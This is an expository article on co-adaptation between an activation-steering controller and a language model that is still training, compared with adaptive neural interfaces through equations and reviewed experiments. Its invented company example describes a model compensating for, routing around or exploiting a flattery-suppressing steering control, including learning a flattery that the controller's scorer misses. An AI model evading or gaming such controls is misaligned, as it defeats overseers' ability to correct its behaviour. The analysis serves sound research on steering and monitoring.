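# Co-adaptation between a steering system and the model it steers

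## Steering a model that is still learning

Activation steering changes a neural network's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input. Most work on steering uses a model whose parameters no longer change. If the model keeps training while it is being steered, its parameters adapt to the steering. If the steering system also updates itself, the two systems each adjust to what the other currently does. Engineers call this co-adaptation and have studied it mainly in devices that people control with brain or muscle signals. Researchers have only recently begun to study it in language models.

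Suppose a company trains a language model to answer customers and rewards it for answers that customers rate highly. Customers tend to like flattery, so the answers become more flattering. To counter this, the company runs a controller during training. The controller adds a vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the output of one middle layer of the network, which makes the answers plainer. After every hundred training steps, it scores a batch of answers for flattery from 0 to 100, compares the score with a target of 35, and scales the vector up or down. The example is invented, but people have built each of its parts.

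### Weights, activations and steering vectors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. The weights are the numbers that define what each layer computes, and they change only during training. The activations are the numbers the layers produce for a particular input. Each token has a running vector of activations, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its result to that vector. In GPT-2-XL, an old and fairly small model, the vector has 1,600 entries.

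Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a narrower task. In supervised fine-tuning the data contain the answers, and an optimiser changes the weights so as to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and a score takes the place of the reference answer. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, used both. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt (eight, in their runs) and gives each answer an advantage

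A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the answer's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. When all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing.

In supervised fine-tuning, a controller changes the model's activations but not the target answers, which are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it samples itself, so a controller that steers the sampling also changes the training data.

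Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, place steering beside the older ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations. The commonest form is plain addition,

h′ = h + εv

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and ε is the strength.

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed the steering vector v without any training. They ran two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. A vector for weddings, made the same way, raised the share of GPT-2-XL completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90% when added at the best layer.

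Later recipes average over many contrasting examples:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

with h⁺ the activations when the behaviour is present and h⁻ the activations when it is absent. People use the phrase "difference of means" loosely, and the details vary. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) takes about 50 pairs per behaviour, each pair one prompt in two versions, reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, and scales the result to length one. Chen and colleagues average over the tokens of the answer instead. The procedure in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts from a verbal description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and generates the contrasting prompts automatically. Anthropic also used the vectors as gauges: the strength of the activations along v indicates how far a model has moved towards the trait, during a conversation or over a training run. So the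 company's controller could measure flattery in two places, in the text of the answers or in the activations.

All these recipes measure v on one set of weights. After further training, the direction that corresponded to flattery may correspond to it less well or also correspond to something else, which is called direction drift. A controller that keeps using the old v may then have less effect on flattery or change other behavior too.

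### Three timescales

The fastest change happens within one response. The model's activations differ at every token, and a controller can vary the steering strength ε during generation while the weights stay fixed. A schedule can do this without measuring anything. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a strength that starts high and decays, so that the vector starts a chain of reasoning and the model completes it as it normally would. Other designs use feedback. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which deals with models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, sets the strength at each moment from the error e = c\* − c, the gap between a quantity's target value and its present value. When the quantity was height, the target was twice the initial height.

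Nguyen and Vu (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, show that popular steering methods amount to proportional controllers, which correct in proportion to the current error. They add an integral term, which accumulates error from layer to layer, and a derivative term, which damps overshoot. The integral term's memory covers a far shorter scale than training, and the control rule stays the same throughout, so the integral term is not a form of learning.

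Weights change more slowly, over hundreds or thousands of training steps, and the change carries over from one response to the next. The controller's own settings make up the remaining timescale: the usual strength, the target, the layer, and v itself if someone re-extracts it. In the company's case the update after each check is

ε ← ε + η(s − 35)

where s is the flattery score and η sets how fast the controller learns. Speeds matter relative to each other. If training can offset a push within a hundred steps, a check every hundred steps will find the push already cancelled, and the controller will read this as a push that was too weak.

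Experimenters usually hold either the steering system or the model fixed. Chen and colleagues computed their vectors before training and froze them, because recomputing them during reinforcement learning would give the training a moving target and slow every step. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) likewise reused one vector for a whole run. Results are much easier to interpret when only one side is learning, but such experiments can't show mutual adaptation, so most of the evidence on it comes from other work.

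### What an observer would see

Ostermann and colleagues count reversibility among the strengths of steering, because switching it off restores the original model. This holds only if the weights haven't changed. If the model was trained while being steered, switching steering off leaves a model that nobody has seen before, and its behaviour provides information about what the weights learned.

Suppose that at the start the company's model scored 60 for flattery without steering and 35 with it, so steering lowered the score by 25 points. After some weeks of training, the company stops everything, resets ε to its starting value, and scores the model with and without steering. The scores below are made up and assume that effects add.

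| Outcome | Steering on | Steering off | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | 35 | about 60 | Ratings have risen for other reasons |
| Compensation | 60 | 85 | More flattery without steering than the model ever had |
| Absorption | 10 | 35 | Steering now overshoots |
| Routing around | 60 | about 60 | Activations still displaced along v |
| Exploitation | 35 on the controller's scorer | varies | A second scorer finds more flattery |

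Accommodation means that the model learns in a way that fits the control and preserves its intended effect. For example, the answers may have become more useful, and customers reward that.

In compensation, weight changes offset the steering push, so steered output stays near what training rewards. This can happen whenever the reward is based on steered answers. Customers' ratings favour a flattery score of 60, but the vector holds it at 35, so any weight change that restores flattery earns reward. Suppose the steered layer computes Wz + b, with a weight matrix W, an input z and a constant b. Changing b to b − εv cancels the push εv exactly for every input, which is why Turner and colleagues describe steering vectors as "virtual bias terms". Many current models have no such constant, so W must change instead. A change ΔW = −εvzᵀ/‖z‖² cancels the push for one input z, but the cancellation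 is generally approximate across varied inputs.

The same algebra with the sign reversed gives absorption, in which weight changes reproduce the effect of steering so that it persists when steering is off. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* (2026) points out that a constant offset cannot be folded into a weight matrix, but the removal of a direction d can be folded in exactly by replacing W with W − ddᵀW. Fine-tuning a single block also cannot imitate all steering. The block outputs x + F(x), where x is its input and F(x) is the term it computes. As *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) explains, steering after the sum acts on both terms, while fine-tuning the block changes only F, so each can express functions that the other cannot.

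Zhang and colleagues aim to produce absorption. They sample answers at several steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, add a bonus to each answer's reward in proportion to the strength used, and apply the resulting update to the unsteered model. This training moves behaviour that at first needed the vector into the weights.

Compensation and absorption describe how the weights changed, but whether the control succeeded depends on its purpose. If the company plans to remove the controller after training, absorption of the plain style is the best kind of accommodation. It can even make sense to steer toward an unwanted trait. Anthropic's preventative steering does this during training so that training shifts the weights less toward that trait.

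Routing around occurs when a suppressed behaviour returns through another internal path while the control remains in place. With steering on, it can look just like compensation. Switching steering off helps distinguish them, since a model that compensated will overshoot, while a model with a second path to the same behaviour need not. The activations also help, because after compensation they lie close to where they would be without the push, at the steered layer or some layers later, whereas after routing around they are still displaced along v even though the flattery has returned.

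Exploitation, in which one learner does better on its own objective by making use of how the other responds, is harder to catch. Suppose the model learns a kind of flattery that the controller's scorer misses, such as agreeing with whatever the customer already believes. The score falls, the controller lowers ε, and with less steering the model's answers get even better ratings. Comparing steering on with steering off at one strength would not reveal this. The company would need a measure of flattery that the controller does not use, and a second training run with the controller frozen. If ratings improve less in that run, part of the original gain came from the controller's response.

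While the controller is running, the flattery score may stay at 35 even as the model changes, and the change shows up in ε instead. If the model's unsteered score has risen to 85, it needs a push of 50 points to stay on target, twice the original. If the model has fully absorbed the steering, it needs no push, and ε falls to zero. If it has learned to route around the steering, raising ε has little effect.

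Real steering is not as simple as this arithmetic. *What Can We Actually Steer* (2025) ran a grid search over strengths from 1 to 20 and found that expression of a trait typically peaked at moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. Past that peak, a controller that answers every shortfall with more strength gets less of the trait, measures a larger shortfall, and adds still more strength. A rising ε could therefore mean that the weights are compensating, or merely that the controller has passed the peak.

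### Interfaces between people and machines

The best-studied systems with two learners connect a person to a device. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes one from the University of Washington. A participant wears a strip of electrodes on the forearm and contracts the muscles to make a cursor follow a target on a screen. An algorithm called the decoder turns the muscle signals into cursor velocity. The participant watches the cursor and adjusts the contractions while the decoder adjusts its parameters. Brain-computer interfaces work the same way with signals from the brain.

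Madduri, Burden and Orsborn (2023), in *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control*, call this a two-learner problem. The user's encoder maps intention to signals, and the machine's decoder maps those signals to device commands. In steering, the model corresponds to the user and the controller to the decoder. The model's weights, which determine what activations an input produces, correspond to the encoder, and v and ε correspond to the decoder's parameters. The error on the screen corresponds to both the training loss and the flattery score.

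Steering a model that is still learning resembles a person's use of a human-machine interface closely enough for the comparison to be useful. In one study that Madduri and colleagues review, people used a fixed decoder driven by body movements and over time formed an internal model that approached the inverse of the decoder, which is a human form of compensation. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) sorts interface designs by whether the decoder leads and the user follows, or the reverse. In these terms, a steering vector that stays frozen while the weights train leads, and the model follows. In *Making brain–computer interfaces as reliable as muscles*, Wolpaw (2025) argues that neurons and software produce an interface skill jointly. In the same way, the vector and the model jointly produce a steered score of 35.

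### Where the comparison breaks down

A decoder takes signals from the body and uses them outside the body, and it affects the user only through what the user then sees or feels. Steering changes the model's computation directly. *Considerations and discussions on the clear definition and definite scope* defines brain-computer interfaces as having a user who actively controls a device, while closed-loop neuromodulation, which stimulates the nervous system and adjusts to the response, has a passive recipient. By these definitions, steering is closer to neuromodulation.

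Some devices decode from the brain and stimulate it at the same time, such as the interfaces discussed in *Manipulation of neuronal activity by an artificial spiking neural network*. *Now is the Critical Time for Engineered Neuroplasticity* describes a counterpart to absorption, stimulation that aims to leave lasting changes in neural circuits, after which the patient no longer needs the device. *Pain Control by Co-adaptive Learning in a Brain-Machine Interface* may be the most instructive case. Its system read pain from activity in the insula, a region of the cortex, and used the reading to control an intervention meant to reduce the pain. When participants actively tried to help, for example by enhancing their brain activity, the insula's encoding of pain got worse. Their adaptation had damaged the signal the controller depended on, and direction drift threatens a steering system in much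 the same way.

The two kinds of learner also get different information. A person at a screen learns from watching the cursor. In the supervised experiments of Chen and colleagues, the gradient passes through the steered activations on its way to the weights, so each update accounts for exactly how the vector affected the loss. A model would probably offset a push faster and more precisely than a person would.

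A person with a prosthetic hand wants it to work, and Wolpaw describes the aims of the brain and the software as similar but not identical. The brain may give more weight to effort, especially as muscles tire. Madduri and colleagues think the user and the machine are unlikely to have exactly opposed interests, because the machine is there to assist, but they also doubt that anyone can align the two perfectly. There is no similar assurance that a steering system's goals won't oppose those of the model it steers. Anthropic notes that training on human feedback can make models more sycophantic, so the company in the example has unintentionally created a real conflict by combining training on customers' ratings with a steering target for flattery.

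A model developer can study co-adaptation more directly than an interface engineer can. The engineer has full knowledge of only the decoder and must infer what the user has learned, whereas the developer can save the weights at every step, freeze either learner, rewind, and repeat the same training without the controller. However, the models of interface learning that Madduri and colleagues survey cover tasks with one or two degrees of freedom. Routing around the controller requires spare internal paths, and a network with thousands of activations at every layer has many.

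## Equations for two learners with a shared goal

The smallest useful model of co-adaptation has one number for each learner. Madduri describes it for a user and a decoder that share the goal of moving a cursor onto a target. In the company's case, the goal would be shared if customers also liked plain answers, since training and the controller would then both push toward them. Even with a shared goal, the two learners can interfere with each other.

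### One surface for both learners

A target appears at position τ. The user turns it into a signal u = Eτ, and the decoder turns the signal into a cursor position y = Du. Together,

y = DEτ

so the cursor sits exactly on the target when DE = 1. Many pairs achieve this, for instance E = 1 with D = 1, or a weak signal E = 0.5 with a strong amplification D = 2.

Each learner pays for the squared miss, called the task error, and for the size of its own setting:

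user's cost = (τ − y)² + λE²

decoder's cost = (τ − y)² + λD²

The second term is the effort penalty, weighted by λ. Effort stands for muscle or neural activity in the user, while in the decoder the penalty limits the amplification. Steering has similar penalties. A developer can penalise steering strength, because strong steering makes text less coherent, and most training already includes weight decay, which penalises large weights.

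At every step each learner moves its own setting down the slope of its own cost. With α as the user's learning rate and β as the decoder's,

E ← E − α · (slope of the user's cost in E)

D ← D − β · (slope of the decoder's cost in D)

The two costs differ only in parts that the other learner can't affect. The user has no influence on λD², and the decoder has none on λE². One can therefore add both penalties to the task error,

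φ = τ²(1 − DE)² + λE² + λD²

and the slope of φ in E equals the slope of the user's cost, while its slope in D equals the slope of the decoder's cost. Game theorists call φ a potential function. Two learners that each attend only to their own cost are in fact walking down a single surface, and as long as their steps are small, every step takes them lower. They cannot chase each other in circles, as learners with conflicting aims can.

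### Where the learners stop

At a stationary point both slopes are zero, which gives two equations:

τ²D(1 − DE) = λE

τ²E(1 − DE) = λD

Multiply the first by E and the second by D. The left sides are now identical, so λE² = λD², and E and D have the same size. They must also have the same sign, because with opposite signs the two sides of the first equation would disagree in sign. Putting D = E and dividing by E leaves τ²(1 − E²) = λ, or

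E = D = ±√(1 − λ/τ²)

In the solution with the minus sign, the user pushes the wrong way and the decoder reverses the push. This works as well as the other solution, and which one the learners reach depends on where they start.

At either solution the cursor stops at y = (1 − λ/τ²)τ, a little short of the target, because the last bit of accuracy isn't worth the effort. The task error is

(τ − y)² = λ²/τ²

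so halving the penalty cuts the error to a quarter. Madduri checked the prediction in a simulation with ten signal channels, λ = 0.25 and a target that alternated between −1 and 1. The cursor settled near three quarters of the way to the target, as the formula requires.

Another stationary point is E = D = 0, where neither learner does anything. When λ is smaller than τ², this point is a saddle, and a slight push that makes both settings grow together sends the pair downhill towards a working solution. When λ exceeds τ², it is the only stationary point, so both settings shrink to zero and the task is not done.

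The two penalties can differ. If the decoder's penalty is κ instead of λ, the same multiplication gives λE² = κD², and the task error becomes λκ/τ². Quadrupling the decoder's penalty therefore doubles the ratio of E to D. By this arithmetic, a controller with a larger penalty on its own strength relies more on the model. Madduri's experiment tested the equivalent prediction for people, using muscle signals from 14 participants.

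Neither learning rate appears in any of these formulas. When the learners share a goal, their rates affect whether they converge and how quickly. When their goals differ, the rates can also affect where they converge. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) reports that, in games between people and an AI, the AI's rate could shift the outcome from one equilibrium to another.

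### How fast each may learn

Close to a stationary point, the surface φ looks like a bowl. Its curvature k measures how quickly the slope grows with distance from the bottom, and one step at rate α multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − αk. Such multipliers are the eigenvalues of the linearised updates. The distance shrinks if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. If the multiplier is negative, the learner overshoots the bottom and comes back from the other side.

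Madduri works the case τ² = 1 and λ = 0.5. Here the curvature is 2 in each learner's own setting, so the multipliers are

1 − 2α and 1 − 2β

and the pair converges when both rates lie between 0 and 1. A rate of one half is fastest, since it makes the multiplier zero. Above 1, each overshoot is larger than the last.

This suggests that an engineer can choose the decoder's rate without knowing the user's, but the example is a special one. A change in one setting usually alters the slope that the other learner sees. With τ² = 1 the strength of this coupling is 2 − 4λ, which happens to vanish at λ = 0.5 and nowhere else. For any other penalty the natural directions on the surface are joint ones. If E and D rise together, the curvature is 4 − 4λ. If one rises while the other falls, it is 4λ. Allowing for unequal rates, the condition for convergence becomes

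α + β − 4λ(1 − λ)αβ < 1

with both rates between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5 this reduces to the separate limits above. As λ approaches zero it becomes α + β < 1, and the learners share one budget of speed. With λ = 0.1 and a user who learns at rate 0.7, the decoder's rate must stay below about 0.4.

A small example shows what goes wrong beyond the limit. Take τ = 1, no penalty, and E = D = 0.9, so that the cursor reaches 0.81. If only the user learns, at rate 0.5, one step takes the cursor to 0.96. If both learn at rate 0.5, each makes a correction that would nearly have been enough on its own, and the cursor lands at 1.15. The next step brings it back to 0.83. Each learner responds sensibly to what the other did last, but together they make almost no progress toward the target.

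Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues had earlier found this kind of trouble in simulation, in *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem* (2017). Their human and machine are both linear learners with a joint loss, which according to Madduri has the same form as φ. The slope in E contains D, so neither learner can compute its own update without knowing the other's setting. Each therefore keeps estimating the other's setting from observed behaviour, using least squares.

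The simulated learners stalled at some settings and failed to stay coordinated at others. They converged quickly across a broad range of settings in between, which depended on an intermediate learning rate for the machine and hardly at all on the human. Müller and colleagues then had people control a cursor under distortion while the machine adapted, and intermediate rates again gave the best performance and the best behavioural ratings.

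The one-dimensional model offers a plausible reason why very low and very high learning rates both do badly. With λ = 0.1 and both rates at 0.01, an imbalance between the learners takes about 170 steps to halve, which would look like a stall, and rates above the limit produce the overshooting just described. The model does not explain as easily why the good region hardly depends on the human. Perhaps people learn slowly compared with the machine. At λ = 0.1, if the user's rate is 0.05, the decoder's rate can go up to about 0.97, so the user's exact speed makes little difference. A language model in training may well learn faster than its controller, in which case the controller's designer couldn't ignore the model's speed.

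Madduri also simulated learners with no access to each other's settings. Each makes small random changes to its own setting, measures the effect on its own cost, and adjusts the setting accordingly. In 100 simulated runs, the pair still approached the predicted stationary point at an exponential rate. Madduri concedes in the thesis that it is open to debate whether a person's nervous system does anything like this. Gradient descent describes a language model's training much better than it describes a person's learning.

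### The flat direction

A smaller penalty λ gives a smaller task error, but setting λ to zero has a drawback, which the table shows for τ = 1.

| λ | E = D | Cursor position | Task error | Curvature when both rise | Curvature when one rises and one falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 3.96 | 0.04 |

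The last column gives the force that restores the balance between the learners, which weakens as the penalty shrinks. At λ = 0.01 and rates of 0.1, an error in cursor position halves in a step or two, while an imbalance between E and D takes about 170 steps to halve.

At λ = 0 there is no restoring force. The surface is φ = τ²(1 − DE)², and every pair on the curve DE = 1 is equally good. The multiplier along this curve is exactly 1, so a displacement along it neither grows nor shrinks. Madduri's thesis calls this case unstable, but strictly it is marginal. If both learners follow exact slopes, they stop at the first point they reach on the curve.

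Real learners are noisy, though. A person's signals vary, and a language model trains on random batches of text. The learners correct noise that moves the cursor off the target, but not noise that moves the pair along the curve, so movement along the curve accumulates. Over time E can double while D halves, but y stays on target, so someone who watches only the cursor would conclude that learning had finished.

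Drift along the curve can also do harm, because the curvature across it, 2τ²(E² + D²), is smallest at the balanced point and grows as the settings move apart. With τ = 1 and both rates at 0.2, the updates are stable at E = D = 1, but the overshoots grow once D has drifted past about 2.2. It is therefore wrong to call the flat direction itself "unstable", though drift along it can lead to instability.

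Steering adds to activations, whereas the decoder multiplies. To see whether this matters, suppose that plainness is a sum m + s, with m the model's own contribution and s the contribution of steering, and let both learners reduce

(T − m − s)² + λm² + λs²

where T is the target. The curvatures are 4 + 2λ when both contributions rise and 2λ when one replaces the other. The second again vanishes with the penalty, and at λ = 0 any split between model and steering will do. Plainness could then migrate from the vector into the weights (absorption), or back, and the company's score would not move.

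A penalty on effort removes the flat direction only when there is a single channel. With N channels, E and D become lists of N numbers. At a stationary point with λ above zero, the two lists are equal and the penalty determines their magnitude, but both can still rotate together without changing either learner's cost. With ten channels, there are nine such directions. In a residual stream with 1,600 entries, a simple penalty on size would determine how strongly the vector and the weights act, but not which part of the activations they use. This freedom is enough for the direction to drift, even if the learners have no conflict of interest and neither makes a mistake.

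### Anticipating the other learner

An adaptive decoder usually fits itself to the user's current behavior, but the user changes in response, so the fit is out of date by the time it is finished. *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (Merel, Fox and colleagues, 2013) proposes fitting the decoder to the user's predicted behavior instead.

Their simulated user follows a target through three-dimensional space. The neural signal depends on the intended position x and on the last position shown on the screen, and electrodes pick up part of it as y. The decoder then estimates the position as

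x̂ = Fy + Gx̂′

where x̂′ is the previous estimate and F and G are the decoder's settings. This is a steady-state Kalman filter, which blends new evidence with a running prediction. For any fixed user there is a standard way to compute the best decoder, and for any fixed decoder there is a standard way to compute the best user, given a cost on strong neural signals. When the two took turns at these computations with full knowledge of each other, the error dropped quickly to a plateau. The final settings varied with the user's starting point.

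In the modified update, the decoder first computes its best settings for its current estimate of the user. It then predicts how the user would re-optimise in response to those settings, and finally re-optimises its own settings for the predicted user. The electrodes miss part of the neural signal, so the decoder predicts only the part they record.

The one-dimensional model shows the benefit. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the best decoder for a beginner with E = 0.2 is D = 1.43, and the user's best reply is E = 0.67. A decoder that foresees this reply chooses D = 1.22 instead, in effect skipping a round. The cursor does slightly worse at first, but once the user has replied, the shared cost φ is 0.21 rather than 0.25, against a minimum of 0.19.

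In the simulations of Merel and colleagues, looking one step ahead improved learning most when the user expected the decoder to change a lot and discounted old experience quickly. Looking further ahead was no better, and it sometimes did worse than ordinary co-adaptation, probably because each further step builds on an approximate prediction. No human took part, so the results are little evidence of whether anyone can predict a real learner well enough. A developer could test this directly by training a saved copy of the model for a hundred steps under a proposed steering strength and observing how its weights change.

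### Can an adapting controller beat a good fixed one?

Two years later, a group with some of the same members argued in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) that the decoder may not need to adapt at all. They start from the observation that performance depends only on the pair of encoder and decoder in use. Co-adaptation is one way to search for a good pair: the user improves the encoder, the decoder improves in response, and the cycle repeats. But an engineer can search the same pairs on a computer before the user arrives, install the decoder from the best pair, keep it fixed, and let the user learn the matching encoder. Co-adaptation cannot reach a better pair, because the engineer has already chosen the best one.

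In the one-dimensional model, the argument holds fully. If D is fixed at √(1 − λ/τ²) from the start, the user's cost is convex in E, with its minimum at the matching E. Fixing the decoder even has some advantages. The user no longer has to share a limit on learning speed with the decoder, and the flat direction disappears because D can't change to offset changes in E.

Merel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on several assumptions. The engineer must know what the user is trying to achieve, which they take to be the smallest mean squared error, and the user must be motivated to achieve it. The engineer must also know which encoders a person can learn, which they represent with a penalty on encoders that change the correlations in neural activity too much. Finally, the engineer must know the noise in the signals, and the search must be feasible. In their searches, with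 up to 200 channels controlling three dimensions, different random starts led to different settings with the same score, much as both lists can be rotated in the simpler model. They add that adaptive decoders implicitly depend on many of the same assumptions.

To test whether people could learn such a decoder, the experimenters built a simulator. A motion-sensing camera tracked a person's hands, a computer converted the movements into six noisy artificial neural signals, and a decoder converted the signals into a cursor position on a line. The natural strategy is to move both hands left or right, but in each of three signal cases the experimenters put heavy noise on that movement and little on another, such as moving a hand up and down or changing the distance between the hands.

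Four people used two decoders in every signal case. One decoder was fitted to the person's natural movements. The other came from the joint search, which favoured the cleaner signals and so required an unnatural movement. After a few minutes of free practice, people had about three minutes to reach as many targets as they could. They nearly always did better with the decoder from the joint search, and their movements came fairly close to the theoretically optimal encoder. The main exception was a signal case in which two people happened to move mostly one hand when asked to move naturally. This changed the distance between their hands, which was the clean signal, and the advantage of the decoder from the joint search disappeared.

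Two people alternated between the decoders and did better with the optimised one. The other participants all used the natural-movement decoder first, so practice could have improved their results with the optimised one. A more serious limitation is that both decoders were fixed, so the claim that adaptation can't do better rests on the mathematics alone. The experiment does show that a well-chosen fixed decoder beats a naive one and that people can learn it within minutes.

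Rabadi (2016), in *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space*, objects that the engineer usually doesn't know the user's loss, meaning the quantity the user wants to keep small. Rabadi compares the total loss L that builds up over T steps while both sides learn with the loss that the best possible user would incur with some given fixed decoder. The main theorem states that co-adaptation wins with probability at least 1 − δ if

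L + ℓM√(2T log(2/δ)) < S

where S adds up the lowest loss to be expected at each step with the fixed decoder, ℓ is the most that a single changed output can alter the loss, and M measures how strongly successive outputs depend on one another. With 1,000 independent steps, ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term comes to about 86, so co-adaptation would have to be ahead by that much.

This is a much weaker result than "co-adaptation beats a fixed decoder". It means only that if co-adaptation is far enough ahead of the fixed decoder's expected performance, then it is probably ahead. Rabadi gives no algorithm that meets the condition and admits that S is "not accessible in general". The proof also seems to have a gap, because it takes a bound that holds for one sequence of encoders at a time and then minimises over all sequences. Finally, the fixed decoder is arbitrary, whereas Merel and colleagues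 compare with the best one.

Rabadi's scoring method does matter, however, because its running total includes mistakes made during learning, while Merel and colleagues measure only how good the pair is afterward. For the earlier beginner, with E = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the first task error is 0.66 with the optimal fixed decoder (D = 0.95) and 0.51 with a decoder that adapts to the beginner (D = 1.43). The adapting decoder also gives the user a steeper slope to learn from. Both arrangements lead to the same final pair, so an adapting decoder can help a learner who starts badly and still have no advantage in the end.

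De Santis (2021) makes the strongest claim for adaptation in *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, which presents simulations as evidence that co-adaptation is superior to learning by the user alone. The simulated user produces movements with eight signals, and the interface compresses them into two cursor coordinates. Any part of a movement that the interface discards has no effect on the cursor, so the user receives a reward equal to the share of each movement that the interface keeps. The user repeats rewarded movements more often, while an adapting interface shifts towards the directions in which the user moves most.

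De Santis ran every combination of 20 learning rates for the user and 20 for the interface, each 20 times. The measure was the angle between the plane of the user's main movements and the plane that the interface reads, where zero is a perfect match. The final angle averaged 11.5° when both sides adapted, but at least 40° at every user learning rate when the interface stayed fixed. Equal rates did best, averaging less than 1°, and a fast interface with a very slow user was among the worst combinations. Müller and colleagues also describe the danger of a machine that learns too fast.

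These results do not refute Merel and colleagues, because nearly every assumption is different. The fixed interface came from a statistical summary of one participant's free movements, so nobody had optimised it for the user's later learning. The simulated user was also far from an ideal learner. It explored poorly because each movement resembled the one before. When De Santis let the user try unrelated movements instead, it came much closer to the fixed interface. Part of the gap between 11.5° and 40° is therefore due to how badly this user learned alone.

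The measure favours adaptation because an interface that adapts to the user's movements will transmit most of them, whether or not the cursor goes where the user wants. De Santis chose this measure so that the framework would work without knowledge of the task, and cites another study in which a related adaptive interface improved both transmission and reaching. But in the simulations, a smaller angle is not evidence of a smaller task error.

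On balance, Merel and colleagues are right about the end point when their assumptions hold, and any adaptive controller should beat a well-chosen fixed one. Adaptation can still help if nobody knows enough to choose a good fixed controller in advance, if the learner is slow or explores poorly, or if mistakes during learning have serious consequences. A developer can choose a good fixed controller by repeating the training run with several fixed steering strengths and keeping the best.

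A steering system can't assume that the best choice will stay best. The argument for a fixed decoder takes the statistics of the signals as given, and Merel and colleagues expect a complete system to need an additional method for tracking slow changes in them. Direction drift would be one such change in a model that is still training.

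## What experiments with adaptive neural interfaces found

According to the equations for two learners with a shared goal, a decoder's learning rate affects whether the decoder and user settle on a solution, its effort penalty shifts work to the user, and its starting point can determine which of several equally good solutions they reach. Madduri tested all three predictions on people. Gillam reports that the experiment appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, and Madduri's thesis gives the details. Older experiments with monkeys followed learning over days or weeks, while Madduri studied only single sessions. None of this work involved a language model, so every prediction below about a steered model is an inference.

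### Fourteen people and an adapting decoder

Fourteen volunteers used the forearm interface, with a grid of 64 electrodes, to follow a target that wandered unpredictably across the screen for five minutes at a time. The decoder was a table of weights D with two rows and 64 columns, and it set the cursor's velocity at each moment to

v = Du

where u is the list of 64 muscle signals. Every trial began with random weights in D, so control was poor at first. People found their own ways of moving the cursor. Some used the wrist like a joystick, and others opened and closed a fist or pointed a finger.

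About every 20 seconds the computer refitted the decoder to the data it had just recorded. It first looked for the decoder D(optimal) that minimised

(velocity error)² + λ‖D‖²

The velocity error is the gap between the decoded velocity and the velocity needed to reach the target, ‖D‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is the effort penalty. The computer then moved the decoder only part of the way towards this optimum:

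D ← αD(old) + (1 − α)D(optimal)

This rule, called SmoothBatch, comes from work by Orsborn and colleagues (2012). The thesis calls α the learning rate, but a higher α means slower learning, because α is the share of the old decoder kept in each update. Each update closes a quarter of the gap to the optimum at the slow setting (α = 0.75) and three quarters at the fast setting (α = 0.25). If the optimum didn't change, the slow decoder would need about five updates, or a minute and a half, to get as close as the fast one gets in a single update.

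Madduri combined the two rates with two penalties (λ = 100 and λ = 1,000) and two random starting points (all weights positive or all negative), which gives eight conditions. Each person did one trial in every condition, in random order, and then repeated the set, for 16 trials in all.

Tracking improved within trials, but the decoder alone might have caused that. To check whether people were learning too, Madduri measured how each muscle signal varied with the direction the person was trying to move. This pattern changed in all 14 people between the first and last 30 seconds of a trial. The changes became smaller as the session went on, and people tracked better in the second set of trials than in the first. Since the decoder started from random weights every time, the improvement between sets must have come from the people.

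### How fast the decoder should adapt

Tracking error was higher with the fast decoder throughout the trials, and it fell less between the first and last 30 seconds. Madduri compared each participant's improvement with the two decoders using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and obtained p = 0.0001. That is the smallest value possible with 14 participants, so every participant must have improved more with the slow decoder.

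People also changed their own encoders less when the decoder was fast. Madduri estimated each encoder from the muscle signals and from what the person saw on the screen. Together, the encoder and decoder approached the combination that gives perfect tracking more closely with the slow decoder than with the fast one. Madduri suggests that the fast decoder may have changed too quickly for people to keep up. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, warns that such estimates reflect the joint system and do not uniquely identify what the user learned. The tracking errors don't depend on these estimates, so the finding that the fast decoder harmed performance is more certain than the finding that people changed their encoders less.

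Madduri also raises a simpler explanation, which is that a slow decoder is less affected by random fluctuations in the muscle signals. The fast decoder takes 75% of its weights from the latest 20 seconds of data, and the slow one only 25%. If the random errors in successive refits are independent, the decoder's own error variance is

(1 − α) / (1 + α)

times that of a single refit. This comes to 0.60 for the fast setting and 0.14 for the slow one, a ratio of about four. Noise of this size would trouble even a user who had stopped learning.

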